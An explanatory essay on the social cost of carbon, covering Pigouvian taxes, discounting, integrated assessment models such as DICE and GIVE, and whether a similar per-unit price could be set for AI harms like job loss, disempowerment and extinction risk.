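# The social cost of carbon as a model for pricing the harms AI may do to future generations

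## What the social cost of carbon measures, and what an AI version would have to measure

The social cost of carbon (SCC) is the present value, in money, of all future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists estimate it with computer models that link the economy, emissions, the climate and damages. Governments use it to judge whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost. Carbon dioxide can stay in the air for centuries, so most of the benefit of a cut made today goes to people who are now children or not yet born. The economist R. David Simpson, in *How Do We Price an Unknowable Risk?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2022), describes the figure as the sacrifice today's society is willing to make for posterity.

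A few writers have asked whether harm from artificial intelligence, including human extinction, could be priced in the same way. The method they would borrow is older than climate economics and starts from the idea of an externality.

### Externalities and Pigouvian taxes

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and are not compensated. Suppose a brickworks stands upwind of a laundry, and the soot from each tonne of coal it burns costs the laundry £4 in rewashing. The brickworks earns £10 from the first tonne it burns each day and less from each further one, down to £1 from the last. It burns the last tonne because it still gains £1, but that tonne leaves the two businesses £3 worse off in total.

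A Pigouvian tax charges each unit of a harmful activity an amount equal to the external damage it does, which here would be £4 a tonne. The brickworks would stop burning every tonne that earns it less than £4 and keep burning the rest, and no official would need to know how to make bricks. The tax is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who set out the argument in 1920 with industrial smoke as one of his examples, though Faivre and Cen (2026) note in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that he never used the word "externality". They also point out that the revenue does not automatically reach the people harmed. The £4 goes into general public spending unless a law directs it to the laundry.

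The tax has to match the marginal damage, which is the extra damage from one more small unit with everything else unchanged. If the soot from ten tonnes costs the laundry £40 and from eleven tonnes £46, the marginal damage of the eleventh tonne is £6, although the average over all eleven is about £4.18. The right charge at that point is £6, because the brickworks is deciding only about the next tonne.

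### From one tonne to one sum

The SCC is the marginal damage of carbon dioxide, added up over time. As a formula:

$$\text{SCC} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \frac{D_t^{+1} - D_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

$D_t$ is the money value of climate damage in year $t$. $D_t^{+1}$ is the damage in the same year in an otherwise identical world where somebody emits one extra tonne now. The difference is the damage that tonne causes in that year. $T$ is the last year the calculation includes, and $r$ is the discount rate.

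The discount rate is the yearly rate at which the calculation marks down a future dollar against one today. At 5 per cent, $105 next year counts the same as $100 now. Over long periods the choice of rate swamps almost everything else: Simpson works out that $100 a century away is worth $24.90 today at 1.4 per cent, $8.46 at 2.5 per cent and about 76 cents at 5 per cent. A tonne that did exactly $1 of damage in each of the next hundred years would have an SCC of $100 with no discounting, about $37 at 2.5 per cent and about $20 at 5 per cent. (The official US figure of $51 a tonne in 2021 rested on 3 per cent.)

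Some of the damage is death, which economists value using the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Someone who would pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying has a VSL of $10 million. Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, stresses in the Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that the VSL measures the value of small reductions in risk, not the market price of any particular person.

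The whole calculation is a chain of six links, and an AI version would need something in every one of them.

| Link | Carbon | An AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Unit emitted | One tonne of carbon dioxide | An amount of some AI activity, such as computing power or the release of a model |
| Physical response | The warming that the tonne adds, year by year | The change that the unit makes to jobs, to people's influence or to the chance of extinction |
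| Damage | Lost crops, flooded property, deaths | Lost earnings, lost say over public affairs, deaths |
| Valuation | Market prices and the VSL | The same, plus a value for influence and for a future without people |
| Discounting | A yearly rate applied to money | The same, with some treatment of the chance that nobody is alive to benefit |
| Sum | Over years and over people | Over years, people and possible futures, each future weighted by its probability |

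Readers can examine the choice made at each link separately. Two analysts may agree on how much a tonne warms the planet and still disagree about what a death is worth or whether a country should count damage beyond its borders. Errors in the links also multiply. If damage rises in proportion to warming, an analyst who estimates half the true warming and half the true damage per degree reports a quarter of the true cost.

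### How people not yet born enter the price

An official setting the tax on the brickworks can ask the laundry for its bills, but most of the people carbon emissions will harm do not exist yet. Leigh calls them "unrepresented stakeholders" and notes that they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages, or compensate the living for protecting them. No market records what they would pay for that protection.

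Analysts fill the gap with figures from people alive now. The VSL comes from what living people pay for their own safety, and the discount rate, in what economists call the descriptive approach, comes from what investors have earned on their own savings. Dietz, Groom and Pizer, in *Weighing the costs and benefits of climate change to our children*, explain that standard cost-benefit analysis adds up the welfare of successive generations as though later ones were extensions of ourselves. A person who prefers $100 now to $105 next year is free to make that trade with her own later self. Extending this to later generations is a large assumption, because the same rate applied across two centuries trades one person's loss against another's gain.

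An article from the Cato Institute states the problem as how present generations value damage that will come long after they have died. Future generations have no say in that valuation. If the analyst stops the sum in 2100, people born in 2110 count for nothing. If the analyst discounts lives as well as money at 5 per cent a year, then, as Leigh points out, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five hundred years from now (the ratio is about 39 billion to one). Better climate data would not settle choices of this kind. In *Philosophy protects the climate* (2025), the philosopher John Broome argues that they are value judgements and belong to moral philosophy, even though people make them in practice with the tools of economics.

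Leaving companies to weigh future harms would not help. *The Externality of Discounted Externalities* (Greenfield and Partnoy, 2025) argues that corporate decision-makers typically use higher discount rates than society should, and so produce too many future costs. For illustration, a company that discounts at 10 per cent treats a harm of $1 million in fifty years as a cost of about $8,500 today. At 2.5 per cent, the same harm counts as about $291,000. Even a company that counted all the harm it did to outsiders would, at the higher rate, count distant harm at a small fraction of its social cost.

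### The two kinds of AI harm

AI may hurt later generations gradually and unequally, through lost work and influence, or it may end humanity. The six links would have to cover very different things in these two cases.

Lost work looks like the easier case, but Faivre and Cen say that a firm replacing a worker with software does not in itself create an externality. They would count the wider effects. If AI lowers the value of the same skills in many occupations at once, workers who lose their jobs have nowhere obvious to take those skills. Payroll taxes fall just as more people need public support, and the firm that gained from the switch pays for none of this. A price on lost work would therefore have to exclude part of workers' lost wages and include these spillovers. In practice, this would be difficult because ordinary productivity growth also changes who does what work.

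Lost influence is harder to value in money. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, summarises the "gradual disempowerment" argument that Kulveit and colleagues made in 2025. They argue that economies and states have so far stayed in line with human interests partly because they needed human participation. As AI takes over the work, that need weakens, and voting and consumer choice lose some of their force. The guide compares the result to countries that live off a natural resource, where a small elite can take the revenue without asking much of anyone else or giving much back.

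This kind of harm has winners as well as losers. People can observe it as it happens, correct wrong estimates, and compensate the losers with money from the winners. But it may also become permanent. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and they count that outcome as an existential catastrophe even though people would still be alive.

Total loss means human extinction, after which nobody is left to recover, compensate or learn from the mistake. Leigh therefore separates it from even the worst wars and depressions, which leave survivors who rebuild. The loss includes the deaths of everyone alive at the time and the absence of everyone who would have lived later. Philosophers disagree about whether that absence counts as a loss, in a dispute that Derek Parfit set out in 1984. On the total view, an outcome's value is the sum of wellbeing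 in it, so the missing lives are a loss, and very probably the larger one. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off.

Carbon prices mostly don't depend on whether it counts as a loss if future people never exist, because the people harmed will exist and will be poorer, suffer more heat or die early. A price on extinction risk changes enormously with the answer to that question. It also requires knowing how much one more unit of AI activity raises the probability of extinction, which nobody can observe. Extinction risk would add that increase, multiplied by the whole loss, to the price. Faivre and Cen include catastrophic risk among AI's possible externalities because developers capture the gains while society and future generations bear the risk, and they call estimates of its probability and expected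 harm inherently speculative.

### Who has proposed charging for long-term or extinction risk

In July 2022, a contributor to an online forum asked why economies could not build catastrophic risks into prices, given that efforts to calculate carbon costs had made climate policy easier to work on (Ramiro 2022, *Is there any research on internalizing x-risks or global catastrophic risks*). A commenter replied with a sentence from the abstract of "Incentives for the Long-Term(ist)", a draft paper by Kian Mintz-Woo, a philosopher at University College Cork. The draft proposes making the best available estimate of the long-term costs of an activity or product and adding that cost to the price.

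This is Pigou's rule with the time limit removed. The sentence covers any long-term cost, and mentions extinction only because the forum question was about it. It also assumes that somebody can estimate the cost, which is nearly all of the difficulty. The idea has received little attention since. Mintz-Woo's CV of June 2026 records a month in Oxford in 2021 working on how to internalise externalities, but does not list the paper among his publications. His published work on pricing is about carbon. *Carbon pricing ethics* starts from the common intuition that polluting should not be costless, partly because a cost gives people a reason to pollute less, and goes on to favour carbon pricing over direct regulation. That reason would also apply to AI if the charge came before the harm, since after extinction nobody would be left to impose a fine, bring a lawsuit or pay.

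Leigh's treatment is the more developed one. He gave the Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania on 21 May 2026, opened it under the heading "The last externality", and wrote social welfare as

$$W = E\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

where $c_t$ is consumption at time $t$, $u(c_t)$ is the wellbeing that it brings, and $E$ is an average over possible futures. The rate $\rho$ marks down future wellbeing rather than future dollars, which makes it a pure rate of time preference and a different thing from the $r$ in the SCC formula. The new element is the survival term $S_t$, equal to 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. An ordinary disaster lowers $c_t$ for some years. Extinction sets $S_t$ to zero at every later date, and everything to the right of that date drops out of the integral. A risk of extinction works in proportion: if there is a one-in-ten chance that humanity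 will have ended by some year, that year's wellbeing counts at nine-tenths of its value, provided consumption in the surviving futures is unchanged.

Leigh then gives five reasons why societies spend too little on keeping $S_t$ at 1. Future people bear the consequences but have no say. Survival is a global public good, so each country hopes that others will pay for it. Innovators profit from new capabilities but keep only a small part of the benefit from safeguards, because most of it goes to rivals and later generations. The probabilities are uncertain because there is no long record to estimate them from, as there is for house fires (about 1 in 300 a year), and there may be dangers no one has thought of. Finally, prevention wins few votes because voters don't notice disasters that never happen.

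Only the first of the five depends on giving weight to people who do not exist yet. The other four would hold for a society that cared only about its living members, and Leigh cites estimates by the economist Charles Jones that even such a society should spend heavily on the problem. The case for *some* correction is therefore stronger than the case for any particular price. Leigh asks governments to judge a new technology by its effect on the yearly chance of extinction as well as on output, but he proposes no tax or figure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, estimates what a benevolent planner would pay to avoid AI extinction risk, but as a share of all consumption rather than as a per-unit charge.

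No government appears to have an official price for AI risk. The closest measure that Faivre and Cen describe, in a July 2026 survey mainly about the United States, is a Virginia tax on the electricity that data centres use, apparently the first of its kind in the country. A data centre would owe the same tax for the same power whether it trained a dangerous model or stored photographs. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that technology firms pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. These plans would share out AI's gains or pay for some of its costs. Neither plan bases its rate on an estimate of the damage done by one more unit of AI activity, as a counterpart to the SCC would.

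## How a model turns one tonne of carbon into a sum of money

Economists cannot directly observe the damage done by a single tonne of carbon dioxide, so they compute it with linked computer models called integrated assessment models. William Nordhaus of Yale University published the best-known one, DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), in 1992. It had fewer than 20 main equations, only three of them for the global climate, and it led him to recommend a price of $2.50 a tonne, as Gernot Wagner recounts in *The No DICE Carbon Price*. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) uses the current version, DICE-2023, and puts the cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 at $66.

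### The chain inside DICE

DICE treats the world as one economy that makes one good. Its output in year $t$ is

$$Q_t = (1-\Lambda_t)(1-\Omega_t)\,A_t K_t^{0.3} L_t^{0.7}$$

where $K$ is capital, $L$ is population and $A$ is productivity. $\Lambda$ is the share of output that goes on cutting emissions and $\Omega$ is the share lost to climate damage. People consume part of what remains and invest the rest, so damage this year also leaves slightly less capital for later years.

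To calculate emissions, the model multiplies output by a carbon intensity and adds emissions from land use. The carbon intensity falls by 1.5 per cent a year at first, even without climate policy. The model then subtracts the share of total emissions that policy removes. Barrage and Nordhaus put that share at about 5 per cent under the policies of 2023, equivalent to a worldwide carbon price of about $6 a tonne.

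Emissions add carbon dioxide to the air, and the oceans and land slowly absorb some of it, but they become less effective as they fill up. In a comparison of detailed carbon-cycle models, 30 per cent of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the air after a century, compared with 70 per cent of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes. Older versions of DICE left out this effect, and the 2023 version has a new carbon module to include it.

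The model next calculates how much the added carbon dioxide raises the temperature. Carbon dioxide traps heat in proportion to the logarithm of its concentration, so each doubling traps the same additional amount of heat. DICE spreads the resulting warming over two components, one that responds within a few years and one that takes more than two centuries. Together they give 3 °C of eventual warming for a doubling, a number known as the climate sensitivity.

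The damage function then turns warming into lost output:

$$\Omega_t = 0.003467\,T_t^2$$

where $T$ is the warming since 1765 in degrees Celsius. At 3 °C the world loses 3.1 per cent of its output each year. Because of the square, doubling the warming quadruples the loss.

Last comes welfare. DICE converts each generation's consumption per person into wellbeing, with an extra dollar adding less for the rich than for the poor, multiplies by population, discounts, and adds up the years into one total, $W$. The SCC is the rate at which consumption today would have to rise to make up for an extra tonne:

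$$\text{SCC}_t = -\frac{\partial W/\partial E_t}{\partial W/\partial C_t}$$

$E_t$ is emissions and $C_t$ is world consumption in the same year. The top of the fraction is the welfare lost per tonne and the bottom is the welfare gained per dollar, so the ratio is in dollars per tonne. DICE's software computes both the top and the bottom as a by-product of finding the best policy.

### Running the model twice

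A model that doesn't search for a best policy can reach the same number by comparing two runs. The modeller runs it once as a baseline and again with a pulse of extra emissions in one year. The yearly damages from both runs go into the discounted sum in the first section. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) used this method with a model called GIVE in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*. They added a pulse of 0.1 million tonnes of carbon in 2020, or about 367,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, ran both cases to 2300 and scaled the result to one tonne.

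The baseline matters because damage rises with the square of warming, so the same tonne does more harm in a hotter world. In DICE-2023 the 2020 figure is $66 if current policies continue, but $50 if the whole world adopts the policy that is optimal in the model. Because the damage from one tonne depends on how much everybody else will emit, a modeller has to forecast the world's emissions for centuries before pricing it.

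### A toy calculation

The calculation is short enough to approximate by hand. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45 °C, so one tonne warms it by about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ °C. Some full models also calculate temperature directly from cumulative emissions, including the one in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner, 2023). This example assumes world output of $110 trillion a year, current warming (T) of 1.5 °C, and damage of 0.00236 × $T^2$ of output, using the coefficient from the 2016 version of DICE.

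At 1.5 °C of warming, damage equals 0.53 per cent of output, or about $584 billion a year. The slope of the damage curve at that point is 2 × 0.00236 × 1.5, or 0.00708 of output per degree, so each further degree adds damage at a rate of $779 billion a year. Multiplying this rate by the warming from one tonne gives about $0.35 a year in damage.

That 35 cents recurs every year and grows with the economy, since the same share of a larger output is a larger sum. Discounting shrinks it at rate $r$ while growth enlarges it at rate $g$, and if the warming lasts for ever the whole series adds up to

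$$\text{SCC} \approx \frac{0.35}{r-g}$$

The tonne costs $35 if the discount rate is 1 percentage point above growth, and $14 if it is 2.5 points above. The table repeats the calculation with the DICE-2023 coefficient and with a hotter world.

| Coefficient | Warming | Damage per tonne, first year | SCC, 1-point gap | SCC, 2.5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00236 (DICE-2016) | 1.5 °C | $0.35 | $35 | $14 |
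| 0.003467 (DICE-2023) | 1.5 °C | $0.51 | $51 | $21 |
| 0.003467 (DICE-2023) | 3 °C | $1.03 | $103 | $41 |

The older coefficient, 0.00236, implies a loss of 2.1 per cent of output at 3 °C, so the newer one is about 1.5 times as large. The working paper that preceded the published article, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), describes the increase since 2016 as a factor of almost two. That does not fit the older coefficient given here, so a reader comparing versions of the model needs to check which 2016 figure a comparison uses.

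The toy model gives $21, well below the full model's $66, mostly because it holds warming at 1.5 °C for ever. In the DICE-2023 baseline, warming reaches 3.6 °C by 2100. Raising the toy model's warming to 3 °C closes nearly half the gap. The full model also uses a larger measure of world output, adjusted for lower prices in poor countries, and a discount rate that starts at 4.5 per cent and then falls.

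### Where the damage function comes from

The coefficient of 0.003467 comes from one estimated point. Once a modeller assumes that damage is zero at zero warming and rises with the square of temperature, the loss at one temperature determines the whole curve. Barrage and Nordhaus use a loss of 3.12 per cent at 3 °C, and 0.0312 divided by 9 is 0.003467. Their figure of 12.5 per cent at 6 °C is four times the figure at 3 °C because the formula squares the temperature, and it is not based on separate evidence about damage at 6 °C.

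Barrage and Nordhaus build their damage estimate of 3.12 per cent from three parts. A synthesis of published damage studies contributes 1.62 percentage points. A single study of tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly, adds 1 point. The last 0.5 is their own judgement about what the studies leave out, such as effects that researchers can't yet quantify reliably. The surveyed studies, which account for about half of the total, mostly omit biodiversity loss, extreme events, ocean acidification and social unrest.

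The choice of studies matters about as much as the adjustments. A rival synthesis by the economists Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner supports a loss of about 9 per cent at 3 °C. When Barrage and Nordhaus put that into DICE-2023, the SCC was $124. The formula also depends only on the current temperature, so it gives the same loss, for the same output, whether the world warms by 2 °C in fifty years or in three hundred, which would give people time to move farms and sea walls.

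### FUND, PAGE and GIVE

DICE has one damage function for the whole world. FUND, a model that Richard Tol began in the 1990s and later developed with David Anthoff, has separate functions for different regions and sectors, including farming, energy use, health and sea-level rise. Some of the effects it counts are gains, because moderate warming helps farms in cold places and cuts heating bills. FUND has tended to produce lower estimates of the social cost of carbon than the other models.

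PAGE, which Chris Hope developed at Cambridge, adds chance by drawing its uncertain inputs at random in each run. Once warming passes a threshold, a run may also include a catastrophic jump in damage, which becomes more likely as temperature rises. Suppose, for illustration, that each degree above 3 °C adds a 20 per cent chance of losing 15 per cent of output. At 4 °C the expected loss from the jump alone would be 3 per cent of output, about as much as all damage at 3 °C in DICE-2023. A few runs with catastrophic losses can therefore account for much of PAGE's average.

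US agencies based the official figure on these three models for years. In 2017 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that the models had not kept up with research on the climate, the economy and population. In response, Rennert and colleagues built GIVE, the Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator, from separate modules on an open-source platform. Other researchers can replace the sea-level module with a better one, for example, and rerun the rest. Population and growth projections come from statistical models combined with expert surveys, and GIVE estimates incomes and most damages for 184 countries.

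The damage modules show how varied the evidence under one SCC can be:

- For deaths, a panel of health experts pooled studies of temperature and mortality into one number per region, the percentage change in deaths for each degree of warming. Fewer deaths from cold offset some of the deaths from heat.
- For farming, the module combines a large set of crop-yield studies with a model of world trade, which lets farmers and buyers adjust.
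- For energy, it uses a straight-line relation between warming and spending on heating and cooling buildings.
- For sea-level rise, it divides the world's coasts into more than 12,000 segments and picks the cheapest response for each: build defences, retreat or do nothing.

Rennert and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different draws of the uncertain inputs. The mean was $185 a tonne, and 90 per cent of the results lay between $44 and $413. Deaths contributed $90 of the mean, farming $84, energy $9 and sea-level rise $2. The range for farming ran from a gain of $23 to a loss of $263. The sea-level figure is low partly because the module assumes that governments choose the best defence for every coast in advance, which they rarely do.

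Because the model's parts are separate, the team could also show why their figure was four times the $44 from the 2016 version of DICE. New climate and economic modules raised the estimate from $44 to $59, new damage modules raised it to $80, and lowering the near-term discount rate from 3 to 2 per cent raised it to $185. The last step appears to account for almost three-quarters of the increase, but that share depends on the order of the steps, because their effects multiply. The new damage modules raised the SCC by a factor of about 1.4, and the lower discount rate raised it by a factor of 2.3.

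GIVE and DICE-2023 nearly agree when they use the same discount rate, giving $80 and $87 at 3 per cent, and $185 and $176 at 2 per cent. Barrage and Nordhaus call this agreement surprising. The agreement is good evidence that neither team made a gross error in assembling its model, but weaker evidence that the damage estimates are right, because studies that use the same method can have the same faults.

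### How far recent estimates spread

Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, tried to correct the published literature as a whole. They collected estimates from the past 20 years and surveyed experts, who thought the published figures were too low. The paper reports that the experts thought this because too few studies vary the basic structure of the models, and because the usual damage functions and discount rates bias the results. The team then trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict an SCC from the features of the model behind it. With the mix of features the experts preferred, the mean was $283 a tonne, and 90 per cent of the distribution lay between $32 and $874. The working-paper version gives a median of $185. The mean is higher than the median because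 the distribution has a long tail of very high values.

This method turns expert opinion about models into dollars, so its estimates are only as reliable as that opinion. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (Tol, 2025), a statistical review of published estimates, finds that publication and citation habits may have pushed the SCC up, and that a fairly small network of researchers produces most of the figures. It also finds that assumptions about discounting matter more than the assumed damage at 2.5 °C. An exception is the assumption about whether warming lowers the level of output or its growth rate. Losses in growth compound, which makes the SCC much higher.

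*The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) departs furthest from earlier figures. In most earlier studies, researchers tested whether a country does worse, relative to other countries in the same year, when it is unusually hot. That comparison misses any effect that hits all countries at once, so Bilal and Känzig used the temperature of the whole planet, oceans included. They took one dataset of 43 countries from 1860 to 2019 and another of 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, and isolated the years in which the world was warmer or cooler than its trend, for instance because of El Niño or a volcanic eruption. In the larger set of countries, a temporary rise in global temperature, scaled to 1 °C, lowered world output per person by 14 per cent after six years (95 per cent confidence interval 6 to 22 per cent).

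Bilal and Känzig convert this into a loss of more than 20 per cent for a permanent rise of 1 °C, where earlier work found 1 to 3 per cent. The resulting SCC is above $1,200 (95 per cent interval $399 to $2,015). When they ran the same method on each country's own temperature, the SCC fell to $149, close to the conventional figures. The disagreement is therefore about whether global heat does harm that comparisons between countries can't detect. Bilal and Känzig argue that it does, because droughts, storms and extreme rain follow global and ocean temperature more closely than local temperature. Those extremes account for about half of the effect they estimate.

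There are reasons to be cautious about Bilal and Känzig's estimate. The planet has only one temperature history, no year in it departed from trend by a whole degree, and permanent warming may not have the same effect as a run of warm years. Bilal and Känzig note that their conversion assumes the relationship holds beyond the shocks in their data. Their results also imply that world output per person would be over 20 per cent higher today if the world had not warmed since 1960. They explain that nobody noticed because the loss built up in tiny steps, which is possible but hard to check. Their estimates have also changed between versions. The first version had a loss of 12 per cent per degree and an SCC of $1,056, and the November 2024 version had the same loss but an SCC of $1,367. By the January 2026 revision, the loss had risen to over 20 per cent while the SCC had fallen slightly, so other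 parts of the calculation must have changed. The article has since appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, values it as a test of whether local studies miss shared shocks, but points out that a global average does not show who bears the loss.

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published another prominent estimate in *Nature*, reporting that past emissions had already committed the world to incomes about 19 per cent lower by mid-century. Central banks quickly took up the work. The EDHEC Climate Institute lists it as a basis of the latest scenarios from the network whose climate scenarios they use for stress tests. Critics then found that the results depended heavily on faulty data for one country, Uzbekistan. The three researchers retracted the paper in December 2025 because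 they judged the corrections too large for an ordinary correction notice. The episode shows how widely an error in one data series can spread once other institutions build on a damage function, though it does not show that damages are small.

### Pindyck's objection and the modellers' reply

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised the whole practice in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2013. He argued that modellers had no theory or data on how damage grows at high temperatures, and had in effect made up their damage functions. He concluded that the models were no use for assessing the possibility that matters most, a climate catastrophe, and that their precise outputs gave a false impression of knowledge.

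In DICE-2023, losses rise with the square of temperature and reach 3.12 per cent of output at 3 °C. A curve that rises with the fourth power of temperature can pass through the same point. At 1.5 °C, DICE-2023 gives a loss of 0.8 per cent and the other curve gives 0.2 per cent. Ordinary booms and recessions could hide that difference, so we can hardly tell the curves apart using evidence from the warming so far. At 6 °C, the losses are 12.5 and 50 per cent.

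Moore, Baldos and colleagues (2017) agreed with much of the complaint. *New science of climate change impacts on agriculture implies higher social cost* described the scientific basis of the damage functions then in use as undocumented, hard to trace or dependent on a few dated studies. One way modellers have responded is to replace the guessed curve with components that readers can trace to published research. The paper's work on crops, for example, later became the farming module in GIVE. This approach answers the complaint for moderate warming, but the crop estimates cover only warming of 1, 2 and 3 °C, and GIVE includes just one tipping point, the rapid break-up of the Antarctic ice sheet. Rennert and colleagues expect that adding more tipping points and sectors would probably raise their figure.

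In reply, Barrage and Nordhaus attach a "warning label" to their damage function, which they fitted to warming between 1 and 4 °C, and point out that their scenarios stay in that range for the first hundred years. They think a simple model should make trade-offs clear, not replicate the world. This is a fair defence of DICE at their own discount rate, since a dollar a hundred years away counts for about 2 cents at 4 per cent. At 2 per cent it counts for 14 cents, so the years outside the fitted range matter much more. Pindyck's objection is therefore strongest against analysts who give future generations the most weight.

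Researchers who accept the uncertainty still disagree about whether it should raise or lower the price. The philosopher Mark Budolfson (2023), in *The Social Cost of Carbon, Humility, and Overlapping Consensus on Climate Policy*, wants to guard against governments charging too much. He suggests a tax low enough that the analyst is 95 per cent confident the true SCC is at least as high. On GIVE's distribution that would be $44, the bottom of the 90 per cent range. In Bauer and colleagues' model, uncertainty is a reason for a high price now. They give three rival damage functions equal probability and treat emissions as an investment with bad and uncertain returns, so a cautious investor pays to avoid the worst climate outcomes.

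### What an AI model could copy

A modeller of AI harm could reuse the chain and the comparison of two runs almost unchanged. The baseline would be a forecast of AI development and its effects, and the second run would add one unit of AI activity. Because the design is modular, specialists in employment could improve one link without settling what happens in the others. As with carbon, the answer would depend on the baseline, since one more unit may do far less harm in a world with strong safeguards than in one without them.

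To estimate a damage function for lost work, researchers could also follow climate economists' approach and compare earnings in occupations and regions that adopt AI early with earnings in those that adopt it later. The dispute over Bilal and Känzig's work suggests that such comparisons would miss losses shared by both groups. If AI lowered wages everywhere at once, or weakened all workers' influence over their governments, the comparison would not show the loss because early and late adopters would both suffer it.

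Researchers cannot study extinction in small doses. Budolfson explains the idea of a social cost with an imaginary industrial gas that makes people drunk. After decades of observation, scientists know how many accidents and how much lost output each concentration causes, so they can price one more unit with some confidence. Climate economists have a less clear record, covering about 1.5 °C of warming and many hot and cool years. Pindyck objected to extending the curve beyond the observed range, and for extinction there is no observed range. An analyst could use lesser AI accidents as a substitute, but would then have to invent the entire relation between an accident that people survive and one that kills everyone.

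We also can't infer much about the risk from having survived so far. If AI had carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction in each of the past five years, the chance of surviving all five would have been 95 per cent. If the yearly risk had been a hundred times smaller, that chance would have been 99.95 per cent, so survival would have been very likely in both cases.

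## Whether AI risk has a unit and a climate sensitivity

A price per tonne of carbon dioxide makes sense because one tonne has much the same effect as another, and because scientists know roughly how much warming a tonne causes. A price on AI risk would need a unit as uniform as the tonne and an estimate of how much risk each unit adds.

### Why the tonne works

Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, so a tonne from a cement kiln in Turkey warms the planet as much as a tonne from cars in Ohio. A litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide whoever burns it, so a tax office can calculate emissions from fuel sales without measuring exhaust. Tonnes also add up, so a firm that halves its emissions halves its contribution to warming.

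Warming is also nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but a larger share of each new tonne stays in the air because the oceans and land absorb less of it. These two effects roughly cancel, partly by luck. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimates 0.45 °C of warming per trillion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. Although this rate is uncertain, it is nearly the same for the first trillion tonnes as for the third, so an analyst can estimate the warming from a tonne without knowing who emitted it or how much was emitted before it.

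### How climate sensitivity became a number

In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney compared climate models from two research groups to estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The models gave roughly 2 °C and 4 °C, and the committee reported a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The range changed little until 2021. The IPCC gave 2 to 4.5 °C in 2007 and returned to 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 2013. Its sixth assessment, in 2021, narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C.

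The range narrowed because independent kinds of evidence agreed. Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined three of them in a 2020 review. Physicists use satellites and detailed models to study separate processes, such as how clouds and water vapour change as the air warms. Thermometer and ocean records show the warming since the nineteenth century, which researchers can compare with the heat that the added gases trapped. Ice cores and sediments record how far temperatures fell in the last ice age, when the air held less carbon dioxide. An error in the satellite record of clouds would not cause a matching error in the sediments. Anyone who argues for a sensitivity of 1.5 °C now has to explain why all three kinds of evidence are misleading.

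The Interagency Working Group, the body of US agencies that set the federal SCC from 2010, needed a probability for every possible value as well as a range. It took the shape of its distribution from a 2007 paper by Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker, who started from a simple formula:

$$\Delta T = \frac{1.2}{1-f}$$

Here $\Delta T$ is the climate sensitivity, 1.2 °C is the warming a doubling would cause without feedbacks, and $f$ is the strength of the feedbacks that amplify it, such as melting ice and extra water vapour. The sensitivity is 2.4 °C if $f$ is 0.5, 3 °C if it is 0.6, 4 °C if it is 0.7 and 6 °C if it is 0.8. Because equal increases in $f$ produce ever larger increases in warming, a bell curve for $f$ gives a skewed distribution for the sensitivity, with a long upper tail. The Working Group set the median at 3 °C, put two-thirds of the probability between 2 and 4.5 °C, and cut the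 distribution off at 10 °C. The resulting mean was 3.5 °C, with a 5 per cent chance of more than about 7 °C.

People can dispute each of those choices, and later evidence suggests that the distribution gives too much probability to high climate sensitivities. But the distribution came from a formula with a physical meaning, and researchers could measure $f$.

### Candidate units for AI

According to Faivre and Cen, a tax meant to discourage harm must be based on a quantity that appears in records, is close to the harm, and is something the taxpayer can reduce. Where harm arises in production and is irreversible, they say the charge should fall upstream, near the activity itself. For extinction risk, this suggests taxing the building of models.

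**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators already treat it as a proxy for risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Operations can be counted and added together, but the same number yields better performance over time. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, a developer could match the performance of a 10²⁶ run four years later with about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for the current thresholds to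 work.

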